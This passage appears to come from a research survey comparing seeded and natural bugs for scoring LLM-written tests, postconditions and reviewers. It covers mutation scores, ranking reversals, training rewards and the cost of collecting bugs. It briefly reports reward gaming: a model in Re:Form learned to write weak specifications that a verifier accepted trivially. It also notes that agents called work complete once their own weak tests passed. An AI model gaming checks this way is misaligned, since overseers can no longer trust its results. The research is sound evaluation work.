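Better reviewers in Farrag's study cannot explain this contrast, because GLM-5.3-Flash was a reviewer in both. It was one of the seven lenient reviewers of whole projects, but in Farrag's study it can have accepted at most about 6% of the buggy programs, given how few the six reviewers accepted in total.

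The contrast between 1% and 77% still mixes several causes. The project changes had specifications of about 500 words and code spread over several files. The agent that wrote each wrong change had also missed the error, whereas Farrag's bugs had not been through a similar check. The wrong changes may have been harder to catch partly because the code looked plausible and partly because there was so much to check.

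Some evidence suggests that seeded bugs are not easier to catch. In a test reported in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell injected bugs from natural ones in a mixed set. Models also scored higher on the natural bugs, which were individually easier because each was confined to a single block of code. However, the programmers were judging where each bug came from, and someone can find a bug immediately without being able to tell whether it was planted.

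In *RTLReviewBench*, the mutants were in reference code and the natural bugs were in code written by Qwen2.5-Coder, so the surrounding code differed as well as the bugs. A cleaner experiment would plant the mutants in the model's own correct solutions. If reviewers then missed mutants as often as natural bugs, the surrounding code would explain why the mutants had been easier to catch, whereas if the mutants were still easier to catch, the explanation would be the bugs themselves.

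### Crude damage

Some seeded bugs are so crude that almost any check rejects them. For example, a function that returns text when the caller expects a number fails type and equality checks, and usually breaks the rest of the program. The evidence for such crude bugs comes mainly from instructed bugs, such as those that nearly doubled the score of type checks in the study by Endres and colleagues.

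Farrag found an extreme example in a published collection based on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Of its 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of faulty indentation. Counting these would measure whether Python can parse the file, so Farrag left them out of the review experiment.

Language models trying to write correct code seem to make relatively few syntax errors. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), most reported bugs are functional, meaning the program does the wrong thing, and syntax is easier for models to learn. So a seeded collection full of syntax errors would not look much like a model's natural mistakes.

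But natural failures can be crude too, and researchers often remove the crude ones before scoring a check. In the missile experiment, 21 of the 69 attempts failed the first screen. Twelve of these produced no usable program, five crashed at once, and four ran but gave a wrong answer. Leaving such failures out makes sense for a study of subtle faults, but it can also make a collection of natural bugs look more subtle than the original failures were. An evaluator who removes crude bugs from the natural set but not from the seeded set will create a gap in how easy the two are to catch.

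Crude damage is a poor explanation for the gap between seeded and natural bugs in *RTLReviewBench*, where every mutant compiled and kept the same inputs and outputs as the correct module. Replacing == with != also leaves the type of a result unchanged, though it may make nearly every result wrong. An evaluator could measure how much crude damage contributes by dropping every bug, seeded or natural, that crashes or returns the wrong type, and scoring the same checks again. If the gap stayed the same, crude damage would not explain it for that collection.

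### A misreading that the check shares

When a language model misreads a task, as could happen with the duplicate-removing function, it may write the wrong program and then a check that accepts it. A mutant's bug doesn't come from misreading the task, so no check is written from the same mistake.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested part of this directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Five models wrote programs for short Python tasks, and the researchers kept those that gave a wrong output without crashing. They then discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the hardest remaining one for each task. The same models wrote tests, either in a new conversation with only the task description or in the conversation where the faulty code had appeared. Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, and those written after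 the code caught 14%.

In a separate comparison, the researchers varied only the material in the prompt. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Removing the description as well lowered it by only another 1.9 points, suggesting that models made little use of the description once the prompt included the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own work did not restore detection.

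Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, probably because their assertions more often contained the right expected output. They were not more numerous, did not run noticeably more of the code, and often triggered fewer faults.

This experiment shows that a model copies mistakes from code it can see. A model could also misread the task in the same way when writing the code and when writing the tests, and hiding the code would not prevent that. Tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults, but the experiment cannot show how many they missed because the model misread the task again and how many because no test used the right input.

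Studies of programs that fail together give better evidence that misreadings recur. In the missile experiment, at least two of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports similar results for 224 problems and twelve models. Taking the majority answer of three programs gave only 43% of the reliability improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when the programs came from the same model.

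*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not inherit the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code. The paper leaves open whether the second agent must also be a different model. The results for programs suggest that a different model would help somewhat, since programs from different models fail together less often than programs from one model, but still more often than expected by chance.

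A shared misreading does not always lower the bug-completeness score, however. If a model turns its misreading into an exact postcondition, the correct function violates it, so the evaluator discards it. Only a looser postcondition, such as "the result has no duplicates", is kept and then accepts the wrong function. Much of the harm is therefore a lower share of correct postconditions, which this score does not measure.

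The nl2postcond results allow a rough check. GPT-3.5 wrote all the bugs in that study, so if shared misreadings were the main cause of the gap, GPT-3.5's own postconditions should have shown the largest difference between the two pools of bugs. Averaged over the four prompts, the difference was 0.08 for GPT-3.5, 0.07 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for StarChat. GPT-3.5 therefore showed no sign of being especially bad at catching its own mistakes, although the three models may well have misread some of the same descriptions.

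In practice, a user who asks a model for code and tests has no known-correct program to use for discarding bad tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work as complete once their own tests passed, and that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) proposes writing the intended behaviour as a short list of rules and turning each rule into a test. Without such a list, the tester either skips an unusual case or guesses the wrong answer for it and rejects correct code.

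### Bugs with the wrong label

A program can also fail a reference test because the task was vague and the program's author interpreted it reasonably but differently from the reference author. A correct check would reject that program only if the check's writer happened to choose the same interpretation as the reference author.

The missile specification contains such a case. Two of its conditions compare an angle with a threshold without saying which of two ways to measure the angle. The two ways are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers under the rule the specification requires for comparing nearly equal numbers. Programs from one Gemini model measured the angle in a different way from the one used for scoring, so they counted as faulty on the borderline inputs.

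Some accidental bugs in *BugPilot* are even harder to call bugs. In Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses, the agent added a new category of data about technology. A test then failed because it compared the available categories with a fixed list that didn't include the new one. In another project, the agent improved the colour contrast of some text, and a test failed because the stored contrast values were out of date. A repairer could pass the Faker test only by removing or hiding the new feature, which may be one reason accidental bugs had a low fix rate. Sonwane and colleagues do not say how many of their 785 accidental bugs are like this.

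Historical bugs have labelling errors as well. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their 2,457 maintainers' bugs by hand and rejected 12, for reasons such as a description that contradicted the code. A language model reviewed the same 100 and rejected 17, but only 6 of those were among the 12, so the two reviews mostly disagreed about which labels were wrong.

Seeded collections can also contain mislabelled programs. Among the programs in Farrag's MBPP collection that did not compile, 28 became correct once someone restored the indentation, which reviewers had been told to ignore. The labels were worse for the programs marked correct, where Farrag eventually found 79 that failed on valid inputs even though they had passed an earlier audit. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5, although 4! is 24, which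 is not divisible by 5.

When asked for an explanation and a fix, Farrag's reviewers seemed to reject 16.0% of correct programs. With corrected labels, the figure fell to 5.9%, because many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. The correction probably favors the reviewers somewhat, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs they had rejected.

Even a few wrong labels matter when reviewers catch nearly every bug, as with the simulator artifacts in *RTLReviewBench*. But the gap between model bugs and mutants remained after Mahmud removed those artifacts, so wrong labels of that kind cannot fully explain it.

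## When does an easier set of bugs make a score misleading?

An easier set of bugs mainly misleads people who read a score as an absolute claim, such as "these postconditions reject 85% of bugs". Comparing two checks on the same bugs is safer, but their order can still reverse on harder bugs if one check is good only at catching crude ones. Both absolute scores and comparisons become less trustworthy once someone has used the same bugs to improve the checks.

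### The inflation formula

Suppose that a share *a* of the bugs in a pool is seeded, and that a check kills a share *N* of the natural bugs and a share *S* of the seeded ones. The score on the whole pool is then

score = (1 − *a*) × *N* + *a* × *S*

and the inflation, the amount by which the score exceeds *N*, is

inflation = *a* × (*S* − *N*)

A few seeded bugs therefore raise the score only slightly, even if they are very easy. If the seeded bugs are harder than the natural ones, as they were when OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs, they lower the score.

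In the study by Endres and colleagues, GPT-4's postconditions from the simple prompt scored 0.40 on natural bugs and 0.52 on the full pool. If half the pool was seeded, they killed 64% of the seeded bugs. In a pool of 100, they would have killed 20 of the 50 natural bugs and 32 of the 50 seeded ones, or 52 in all.

Endres and colleagues did not report the share of seeded bugs, but the formula gives a minimum. With the base prompt and no solution shown, GPT-3.5's postconditions scored 0.62 on natural bugs and 0.72 on all bugs. Even if they killed every seeded bug, seeded bugs would have to make up at least 0.10 ÷ 0.38, or about a quarter, of the total. This minimum is approximate because the share varied between problems.

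Nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount, because the inflation differed threefold across settings that used the same bugs.

### When the order changes

The same twelve settings kept their order whether they were scored on natural bugs or on all bugs. Of their 66 pairs, 64 rank the same way on both scores, and the other two are tied on one of the scores. A researcher could have used either score to find which model and prompt wrote the strongest postconditions.

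This is weaker support than it looks, because the natural bugs count towards both scores. If half the pool was seeded, the formula also gives each setting's score on the seeded bugs alone, and two pairs of settings swap order on those scores. The margins are 0.01 and 0.03, small enough to come from rounding.

The ranking of two checks changes only if one does better on natural bugs and the other on seeded ones. In an invented example, tool A writes a few exact checks, and tool B writes many loose ones that catch crude faults, such as a result of the wrong type.

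| Share of seeded bugs | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| One third | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Tool A leads by 0.10 on natural bugs and trails by 0.20 on seeded ones. If a tool leads by *d* on natural bugs and trails by *e* on seeded ones, it falls behind overall once the seeded share exceeds *d* ÷ (*d* + *e*), which here is one third. The smaller *d* is relative to *e*, the smaller the share of seeded bugs needed to reverse the order.

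Results in *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show a reversal of this kind. The paper compares models that write tests on two measures. The first is the share of operator mutants their tests killed on HumanEval+, the expanded version of HumanEval. The second, more practical measure is how well the tests picked out a correct solution from the 10 or 20 that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote for each problem. The wrong solutions among these are model bugs.

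| Test writer | Mutants killed | Correct pick from 10 | Correct pick from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 48.8% | 62.8% |

Qwen3-14B's tests killed 13 percentage points more mutants than CodeRM-8B's, but using them to choose among 20 candidate solutions gave a correct one for ten fewer of the 164 problems. The type of bug may not fully explain this, because CodeRM-8B also wrote more tests per problem (7.6 on average, compared with 5.1), and more tests can help to separate similar candidates. Still, an evaluator who compared these two models by mutation score would have chosen the one that was worse at selecting correct solutions.

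### Comparing variants on fixed mutants

A mutation score is more reliable when an evaluator changes one thing about a test and reruns it on the same mutants. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, did this with the tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checked that the racetrack-shaped loop flown by waiting aircraft was within 6% of its expected width. But the test calculated the expected width using the simulator's own turn-radius function and the simulated aircraft's actual speed. When a mutant cut that speed from 230 to 200 knots, the loop narrowed by 24%, but the expected width shrank with it, so the test passed.

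Canedo changed the test to calculate the expected width from published speeds instead, without adding an assertion. This and a smaller change of the same kind raised the kills from 12 to 21 of the same 46 mutants. Canedo also tried the reverse on a sound timer test that had killed 18 of 19 mutants. When rewritten to use the timer's own record of the elapsed time, the test killed only 14.

The repaired test killed every mutant the original had killed, plus nine more. The comparison is unusually safe because the repaired test scores at least as high whatever weight an evaluator gives each mutant, so nobody has to decide which mutants resemble real bugs. If each version had killed some mutants that the other missed, their ranking would have depended on the weights.

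However, only the ranking is reliable. The simulator's hand-written tests already killed 35 of the 46 mutants, and adding the repaired test raised the total to 36. A project that runs both would therefore gain far less than the increase from 12 to 21 suggests. The result also comes from a single system whose author wrote the tests. But the analysis did help find real bugs. Canedo wrote a check that it had shown to be missing, and the check exposed two defects that had not surfaced in use.

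### One fault, eight mutants

Eight of the nine extra kills in Canedo's experiment were, in Canedo's words, "one symptom counted eight ways". The same three tests killed all eight mutants, and six of the eight changed the same expression, which chooses the aircraft's speed.

Redundant mutants like these can distort a score in either direction. The table shows the test's score before and after the change that let it kill the eight mutants, first counting every mutant separately and then counting the eight as one.

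| | All 46 mutants | The eight counted as one (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 13 killed (28%) | 13 killed (33%) |
| After | 21 killed (46%) | 14 killed (36%) |

The redundant mutants made the test look worse than it was while it missed this fault, and better than it was once it caught the fault. Without them, the improvement shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 3. The second count isn't definitive either, because Canedo could identify redundant mutants only with the 13 tests available, and more tests might distinguish some of the eight.

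Redundant mutants can also change how test suites rank. Suppose 18 mutants represent three faults, with 12 mutants for the first, four for the second and two for the third. A suite that catches only the first fault scores 67%, while a suite that catches the other two scores 33%. Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016), in *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, treated redundancy as a danger to testing research because it can lead an experiment to the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

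Equivalent mutants left in the count have a simpler effect, because they lower every score on the same program by the same proportion. In another part of the simulator, the hand-written tests killed 48 of 50 mutants and the other two were equivalent, so the highest possible score was 96%. Two test suites for that code would still rank in the same order, but a comparison with a program that has more equivalent mutants would be unfair.

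Removing equivalent mutants creates the opposite risk. Someone who can't think of an input that kills a hard mutant may remove it as equivalent, which raises the score. In the simulator's collision-avoidance code, 165 mutants survived all the tests. Canedo examined a random 30 of them and at first judged six impossible to kill, then wrote tests that killed four of the six.

### What "complete" means in POSTCONDBENCH

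Unlike a mixed pool, *POSTCONDBENCH* contains only seeded bugs. Zhang and Zhai built it from 420 functions in 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. They started with 10,000 popular projects, got 941 of them to run automatically, and kept functions with a real explanatory comment, some complexity and tests that run at least 90% of their lines.

Each function has operator mutants, which standard mutation tools make using eleven kinds of change per language, and instructed bugs, which GPT-4o mini makes by rewriting one line. Zhang and Zhai dropped any mutant that passed all the tests, and any that crashed, since a crash would stop the program before the postcondition could run. Dropping the crashes also removes one kind of crude bug.

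They then had to confirm that each function could have a complete set of postconditions. They gave GPT-5 mini a line-by-line comparison of every mutant with the original code, and it drafted postconditions meant to reject them all. Where a draft missed a mutant, two experts revised it until none survived. If they could not, they dropped the function, which removed 87 of 297 Python functions and 24 of 234 Java ones. The most common reasons were technical. For example, a postcondition cannot inspect a sequence that can be read only once, because reading it would use it up.

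The reference postconditions are therefore complete for a list of mutants that their writers could see. They aren't used to score other models, but writing them determined which functions and mutants stayed in the benchmark. Nobody has checked how many natural bugs they would miss.

Zhang and Zhai checked whether sets that are complete against one kind of seeded bug are also complete against the other. Depending on the language and prompt, 4% to 19% of GPT-5's sets that killed every bug of one kind missed at least one of the other kind. Natural bugs are a third kind and could well expose more gaps.

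The two kinds also affect models differently. The table shows how often each model wrote a complete set, depending on which mutants counted.

| Model | All mutants | Operator mutants only | Instructed bugs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.5% | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.5% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.2% |

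The models rank in the same order in every column, which supports using the benchmark to rank them. But GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1.5 when only operator mutants count, because Claude's postconditions missed more instructed bugs. A slightly stronger Claude would have come first or second depending on how Zhang and Zhai made the bugs.

GPT-5's best results, 17% in Python and 43% in Java, could overstate or understate how well it would do on real bugs. If natural bugs are harder to catch than these mutants, fewer sets would be complete. But an all-or-nothing score counts a set as incomplete even if it misses only one of more than twenty mutants, and that mutant may be a change that no programmer would make.

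### When the evaluator supplies the inputs

Known bug-triggering inputs also raise a bug-completeness score. Richter and Wehrheim found this for contracts from GPT-5 and the two other models they tested, using bugs that Endres and colleagues had collected.

| Contract writer | Rejects every bug, known inputs | Rejects every bug, CrossHair searches | Bugs killed when CrossHair searches |
|---|---|---|---|
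| GPT-5 | 39.5% | 29.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 25.2% | 73.7% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 18.4% | 12.9% | 69.1% |

The first two columns count only contracts that CrossHair found no fault with on the correct program. The third column gives the share of bugs that CrossHair caught with at least one of a model's contracts. Known inputs raised the share of complete contracts by 6 to 10 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking.

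Richter and Wehrheim also used 31 mistakes that people had made while writing solutions to introductory programming exercises. With each model's contracts, CrossHair found 14 of the 31, or 45%, well below the 69% to 74% it had killed in the other pool. Most of the drop reflects the limits of the tool on these programs, because CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the 31 even when it had a correct contract written by a person, and 14 of 19 is 74%. The three models tied even though GPT-5's contracts had been complete more than twice as often as CodeQwen's, but a test with only 31 bugs could easily miss a modest difference between them.

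### Mutant kills as a training reward

Several research groups now train language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for killing mutants. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

A reward for correctness alone does not work. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model was rewarded when the verifier accepted its specifications for Dafny programs, and it learned to write weak ones that the verifier accepted trivially. *Re:Form* then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference one. Huang and colleagues use altered outputs in *SpecRL* for a similar purpose, giving a higher reward to specifications that reject wrong results.

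Rewarding tests for the mutants they catch can also go wrong, because a test that fails on everything catches every mutant. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), which trains a model to write test plans for hardware designs, deals with this by counting caught mutants only after the plan passes a check of basic functionality.

The main doubt is whether a model trained on mutants gets better at catching anything else. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, offer the best evidence that it does. They trained Qwen3.5 models to write tests for about 10,500 Python functions, with this basic reward:

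reward = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct program + 0.8 × mutation score

They added a bonus for short test suites and extra credit for each test that killed a mutant. They then tested the models on new functions with operator mutants and on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems where the bugs were wrong solutions that contestants had submitted. The table gives the share of bugs caught by the smallest model's first five tests.

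| Training | New library functions (mutants) | HumanEval+ (mutants) | CodeContests (human mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Basic reward only | 18.9% | 69.2% | 10.0% |
| MIST-RL's method | 31.3% | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 81.6% | 44.6% |

The model trained with the full Ockhamareto method caught almost four times as many human mistakes as the untrained one, and the two strongest methods ranked in the same order on every set. Some of this gain came from writing more valid tests. On CodeContests, the share of tests that passed on the correct solution rose from 13.8% to 61.5%. But the MIST-RL method reached 64.1% on that measure and still caught fewer mistakes, so Ockhamareto's tests were also better at catching mistakes.

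The basic reward helped on new library functions and hurt slightly on human mistakes. The kind of bug is probably not the cause of this apparent change of order, because the reward also hurt on two other sets scored with mutants.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that the practical gain can be much smaller. They rewarded their model for each test that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed, and penalised tests that added nothing. In one example, a function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips the rotation by one place. The trained model tested the list [2,1], which needs that rotation to be sorted, while CodeRM-8B's tests missed it.

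Training of this kind raised the kill rate by 28.5 percentage points over CodeRM-8B. But when the tests were used to pick a correct solution from those Llama 3 had written, the gain was 3.05 points with 10 candidates (five more of the 164 problems solved) and 1.21 points with 20 (two more). Picking solutions leaves less room for improvement, because for 30% of the problems none of the 10 candidates was correct. Even so, someone using the kill rate to predict these gains would expect them to be much larger.

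Some training studies can't detect such a gap because they test on mutants too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains a model to say whether a program is correct or to give an input that proves it wrong. Its 7,358 "real bugs" are operator mutants that fail at least one test, and so are the bugs in the held-out set. They are real in the sense that the programs give wrong answers, but success on them doesn't show whether the model would find a mistake that a person made.

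A mutation score can also become a target without any training. The method in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) puts a list of killed and surviving mutants in the prompt and asks the model for tests that raise the score as far as possible. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a test suite, but if an evaluator then scores the suite on the same mutants, the result mostly measures how well the model used the list. Scoring it on mutants from a different tool, or on natural bugs, would show whether the tests catch bugs that were not listed in the prompt.

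## What does it cost to collect natural bugs?

A natural bug costs anywhere from a few cents of computing to several hours of skilled work, depending mainly on how rare the mistakes are and how hard it is to get the faulty program running. Bugs in model-written programs become more expensive to collect as models improve, because an evaluator has to sample more programs to find a wrong one. A few hundred natural bugs are enough to check whether a score on seeded bugs can be trusted, and collecting them costs far less than replacing the whole seeded set.

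### What the evaluator pays for

To collect natural bugs, an evaluator first gathers programs, either by asking a model for many solutions or by searching a project's history, and removes duplicates. The evaluator then has to prove that each remaining program is wrong, usually with a test that fails on it and passes on a corrected version. Running that test requires the right versions of the language, the libraries and the test tools. Someone should then check a sample of the labels by hand, and the collection has to be updated as models and projects change.

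Seeded bugs also need tests and an environment, but thousands of them can share one environment because they are all made by altering the same version of a project. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made 50,137 bugs in more than 120 Python projects using 125 saved environments, which took up about 290 gigabytes in all. Historical bugs come from versions of a project written years apart, and older code needs older libraries. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, saved an environment for each of 2,438 tasks from the histories of 11 Python projects. These environments took up 6 terabytes, roughly 400 times as much storage per bug as in *SWE-smith*.

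Short, self-contained functions such as HumanEval's need almost no environment, so the main cost there is sampling.

### Sampling a model until it fails

Suppose a model's solutions to a task are wrong with probability *p*, and a share *d* of the wrong ones contain a mistake the evaluator hasn't already collected. Each sample then adds *p* × *d* new bugs on average, so collecting *m* distinct bugs takes about

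samples needed = *m* ÷ (*p* × *d*)

With *d* = 0.5, collecting 30 distinct bugs takes 30 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5) = 200 samples from a model that fails 30% of the time, and 3,000 from a model that fails 2% of the time. The table prices each sample at 3.93 cents, which is what Yang, Lieret and colleagues paid on average each time a model rewrote a function in a real project.

| Failure rate | Samples for 30 distinct bugs | Cost for one function | Cost for 100 functions |
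|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | $8 | $790 |
| 10% | 600 | $24 | $2,360 |
| 2% | 3,000 | $118 | $11,790 |

Short exercises cost less per attempt, but the ratio between the rows stays the same. If a model's failure rate on a benchmark falls from 30% to 2%, each natural bug collected from it there costs fifteen times as much.

The formula gives optimistic estimates because *d* falls as the collection grows. Suppose a model makes only three different mistakes on a task, and they account for 80%, 15% and 5% of its failures. An evaluator would need about 22 failures on average to see all three, so *d* averages 0.14. That takes about 72 samples at a failure rate of 30% and nearly 1,100 at 2%, and further sampling won't produce a fourth mistake. Endres and colleagues reached this limit on some problems and made up the shortfall with instructed bugs.

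An average failure rate can also hide differences between tasks. A rate of 2% might mean that the model fails each task in 2% of attempts, or that it always fails 2% of the tasks and never fails the rest. In the second case, most tasks would yield no bugs no matter how many samples the evaluator took.

Hamidi and colleagues generated 233,300 programs, of which about 32% were faulty. They kept only the hardest bugs, which lowered *d* in the formula to 0.08 and left one bug for every 38 programs generated. The yield ranged from one bug per 29 programs on a collection of library-heavy tasks to one per 71 on a small collection of practical tasks.

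### The same method with and without an instruction to fail

Yang, Lieret and colleagues made some of their bugs by telling a model to add an error to a function. For others, they deleted a function's body and asked the model to rewrite it from the first line and the comment, without mentioning bugs. In both cases, a candidate counted as a bug if it broke at least one test that had passed before. The rewrites that failed are model bugs by the definition used here, although the earlier comparison with *BugPilot* grouped them with rule-made bugs.

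| Instruction to the model | Cost per attempt | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a bug | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 0.7¢ |
| Write the function | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 11.2¢ |

A natural bug cost more than 16 times as much as an instructed one. Most of the difference comes from the higher cost of each attempt, since the model had to read the whole file to write the function again. Attempts also produced a bug less often, which raised the cost by a further factor of 1.6.

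Eleven cents is still cheap, but the 35% probably includes some reasonable rewrites of vaguely described functions. An evaluator would have to check these bugs before treating them all as mistakes.

### Making the model fail more often

Evaluators often avoid collecting thousands of samples by raising the failure rate or the variety of failures, usually in ways that make the resulting set of bugs less natural.

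Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, which produces more varied mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, and Endres and colleagues used 0.9. Users who run the model at a lower temperature would rarely see some of these mistakes.

A weaker model fails more often, but its mistakes may differ from those of the model whose code the tests and specifications will have to check. GPT-3.5's failures in the nl2postcond study, for example, may be weak evidence of the mistakes a 2026 model would make.

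Hamidi and colleagues included defective task descriptions because vague prompts also produce more failures. But ambiguity added on purpose may not resemble the vagueness of real requests.

These shortcuts may do little harm, and an evaluator can check by scoring the same checks on a small batch of bugs from ordinary settings. The evaluator can also keep the settings ordinary and choose harder tasks, which keeps the failure rate up. Hard tasks tend to come from real projects, though, so this approach needs fewer samples but requires setting up the projects' environments.

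### Pairs of changes in which one repairs the other

Historical bugs need no sampling, since people have already made them, but most candidates are unusable. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a collection called Foresight-SWE from pairs of changes in 35 open-source projects. The earlier change in each pair worked as intended but introduced a defect, and the later one fixed it. In one case, a contributor to Pytest, a Python testing tool, changed how it recognises folders of installed libraries. The new code looked for a marker file that one popular package manager doesn't create, so Pytest began to pick up test files from installed packages for people using that package manager. Reviewers had accepted the change, and the problem was discovered 23 days later.

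The researchers found candidate pairs through comments such as "introduced in" an earlier change, or by tracing the lines a repair altered back to whoever last wrote them.

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| A later change seems to repair an earlier one | 11,609 |
| Language models agree that the earlier change caused a foreseeable defect, both changes include tests, and both date from 2021 to 2026 | 2,262 |
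| The project runs, and the tests fail and pass where they should | 815 |
| A model can describe the original task fully without revealing the defect | 492 |
| Used in the benchmark | 212 |

Only 4% of the candidates remained in the fourth row. The third requirement is demanding because the researchers had to rebuild each project at four points, before and after both the earlier change and the repair. The repair's tests had to fail just before the repair and pass just after it. They also had to fail right after the earlier change, which confirms that the defect was already there.

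The fourth requirement matters only when testing agents that redo the original task. An evaluator who wants buggy and repaired programs for scoring tests or postconditions could skip it and keep all 815.

The median time from the change that introduced a defect to its repair was 88 days, with a mean of 158 and a maximum of 1,215. Anyone who collects bugs from code merged in the past three months will therefore miss more than half of the bugs that maintainers eventually repair. The bugs already found may also be easier to notice than the rest. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leaves out defects that maintainers never discovered.

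Foresight-SWE can also supply bugs written by models. The researchers had eleven models redo the earlier change in each pair without telling them about the defect. On average, 60.7% of attempts passed all the tests for the original task, but only 14.8% also passed the repair's tests. So about 46% of attempts produced code that looked finished but failed a test for a known defect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, the figure was 66%. These bugs came from recent models following ordinary instructions, and each has a test that exposes it. However, the tests target a single defect per task, so repeated attempts would mostly yield copies of the same bug.

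### Bugs that reviewers and users reported

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 tasks in which an AI code reviewer has to find the bug in a code change. Of these tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code collections at one company.

Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the changes were merged. The researchers started with 304,601 changes that had review discussions and filtered the discussion threads with simple rules, which left 472,039. They sampled 8,639 threads, and a language model judged that 865 described a genuine bug.

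Users or developers reported the other half after the change had gone in. The search began with 195,075 changes that looked like bug fixes, of which 57,725 had a well-described problem report. The researchers sampled these, discarded reports that weren't about bugs, and traced each fix to the change that seemed to have caused the problem. They kept 1,168 pairs, at most 12 per project. A language model then rejected 432, often because the last change to a line had only moved or tidied it. Screening out poor descriptions left 689. The researchers dropped tasks whose environment would not build and sampled 500 bugs from each half.

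Bugs are less scarce than these counts suggest, because the researchers examined only 2% of the eligible review threads. If one thread in ten describes a bug, the full set would contain about 47,000. The effort of sorting the threads limited the collection. Yang, He and colleagues spent several weeks revising their filters and inspecting the results. In a final audit of 40 randomly chosen bugs, 37 were valid (92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80.1% to 97.4%). At those rates, a set of 1,000 could contain from 26 to 199 invalid bugs.

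CRBugBench avoids the laborious step of finding an input that triggers each bug, since it counts a human report followed by a fix as proof that the bug existed. Three language models then check whether a review mentions the bug. This works for reviewers, who only read the code. Scoring a test or a postcondition requires running the program on an input that triggers the bug, so an evaluator would have to find one.

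### Published prices

The closest comparison of the cost of natural and planted bugs comes from Flask, a Python framework for building websites. SWE-bench, the collection that SWE-bench Verified was drawn from, includes 11 bugs from Flask. Its builders started from 2,434 changes, of which 107 had both a problem report and new tests. They could construct working environments for 11 of those. Yang, Lieret and colleagues estimate that this took 38 hours of human labour, or about three and a half hours per bug. They then had a model plant bugs in one recent version of Flask. Setting up the project took a person 10 minutes. The model made 402 attempts, of which 267 broke a test, for a total of $2.47, or just under a cent per usable bug.

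Natural bugs take much less time to collect when many come from the same project. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours on their 2,438 tasks, or five minutes each, because tasks from the same version of a project could share most of the setup. They chose 11 projects with many candidate tasks and did not build environments for most of the 64,689 candidates in their pool.

Other groups have used AI agents to do the setup. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, began with 29.5 million changes and ended with 32,079 tasks, one for every 920 changes. Requiring tests cut the pool to 8.6 million, and requiring a linked problem report cut it to about 806,000. They tried to run 583,809 of these candidates, and 7% worked and had a test that failed before the change and passed after it. An agent got only about a fifth of the projects running, though this was a higher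 share than Zhang and Zhai's 941 out of 10,000. In a smaller experiment on 103 tasks, the best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. Paying for retries would therefore yield more tasks, including some from projects that are hard to install.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the highest cost, in *daVinci-Env*. They spent $891,000 building 45,320 environments for Python tasks and another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks, to filter out those that were unsolvable or trivial. About 9,000 tasks remained, at roughly $163 each, although the $576,000 also paid for examples for training models.

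| Source | Collection | Size | Reported cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench's method, as estimated by Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Past changes to Flask | 11 | 38 hours of labour | 3.5 hours |
| Pan and colleagues | Past changes | 2,438 | 200 hours of labour, 10,000 processor-core hours | 5 minutes, 4 core-hours |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Past changes | 32,079 | $1,900 for model calls, 26,400 machine-hours | 6¢, 49 machine-minutes |
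| Fu and colleagues | Past changes | 45,320 | $891,000 | $20 |
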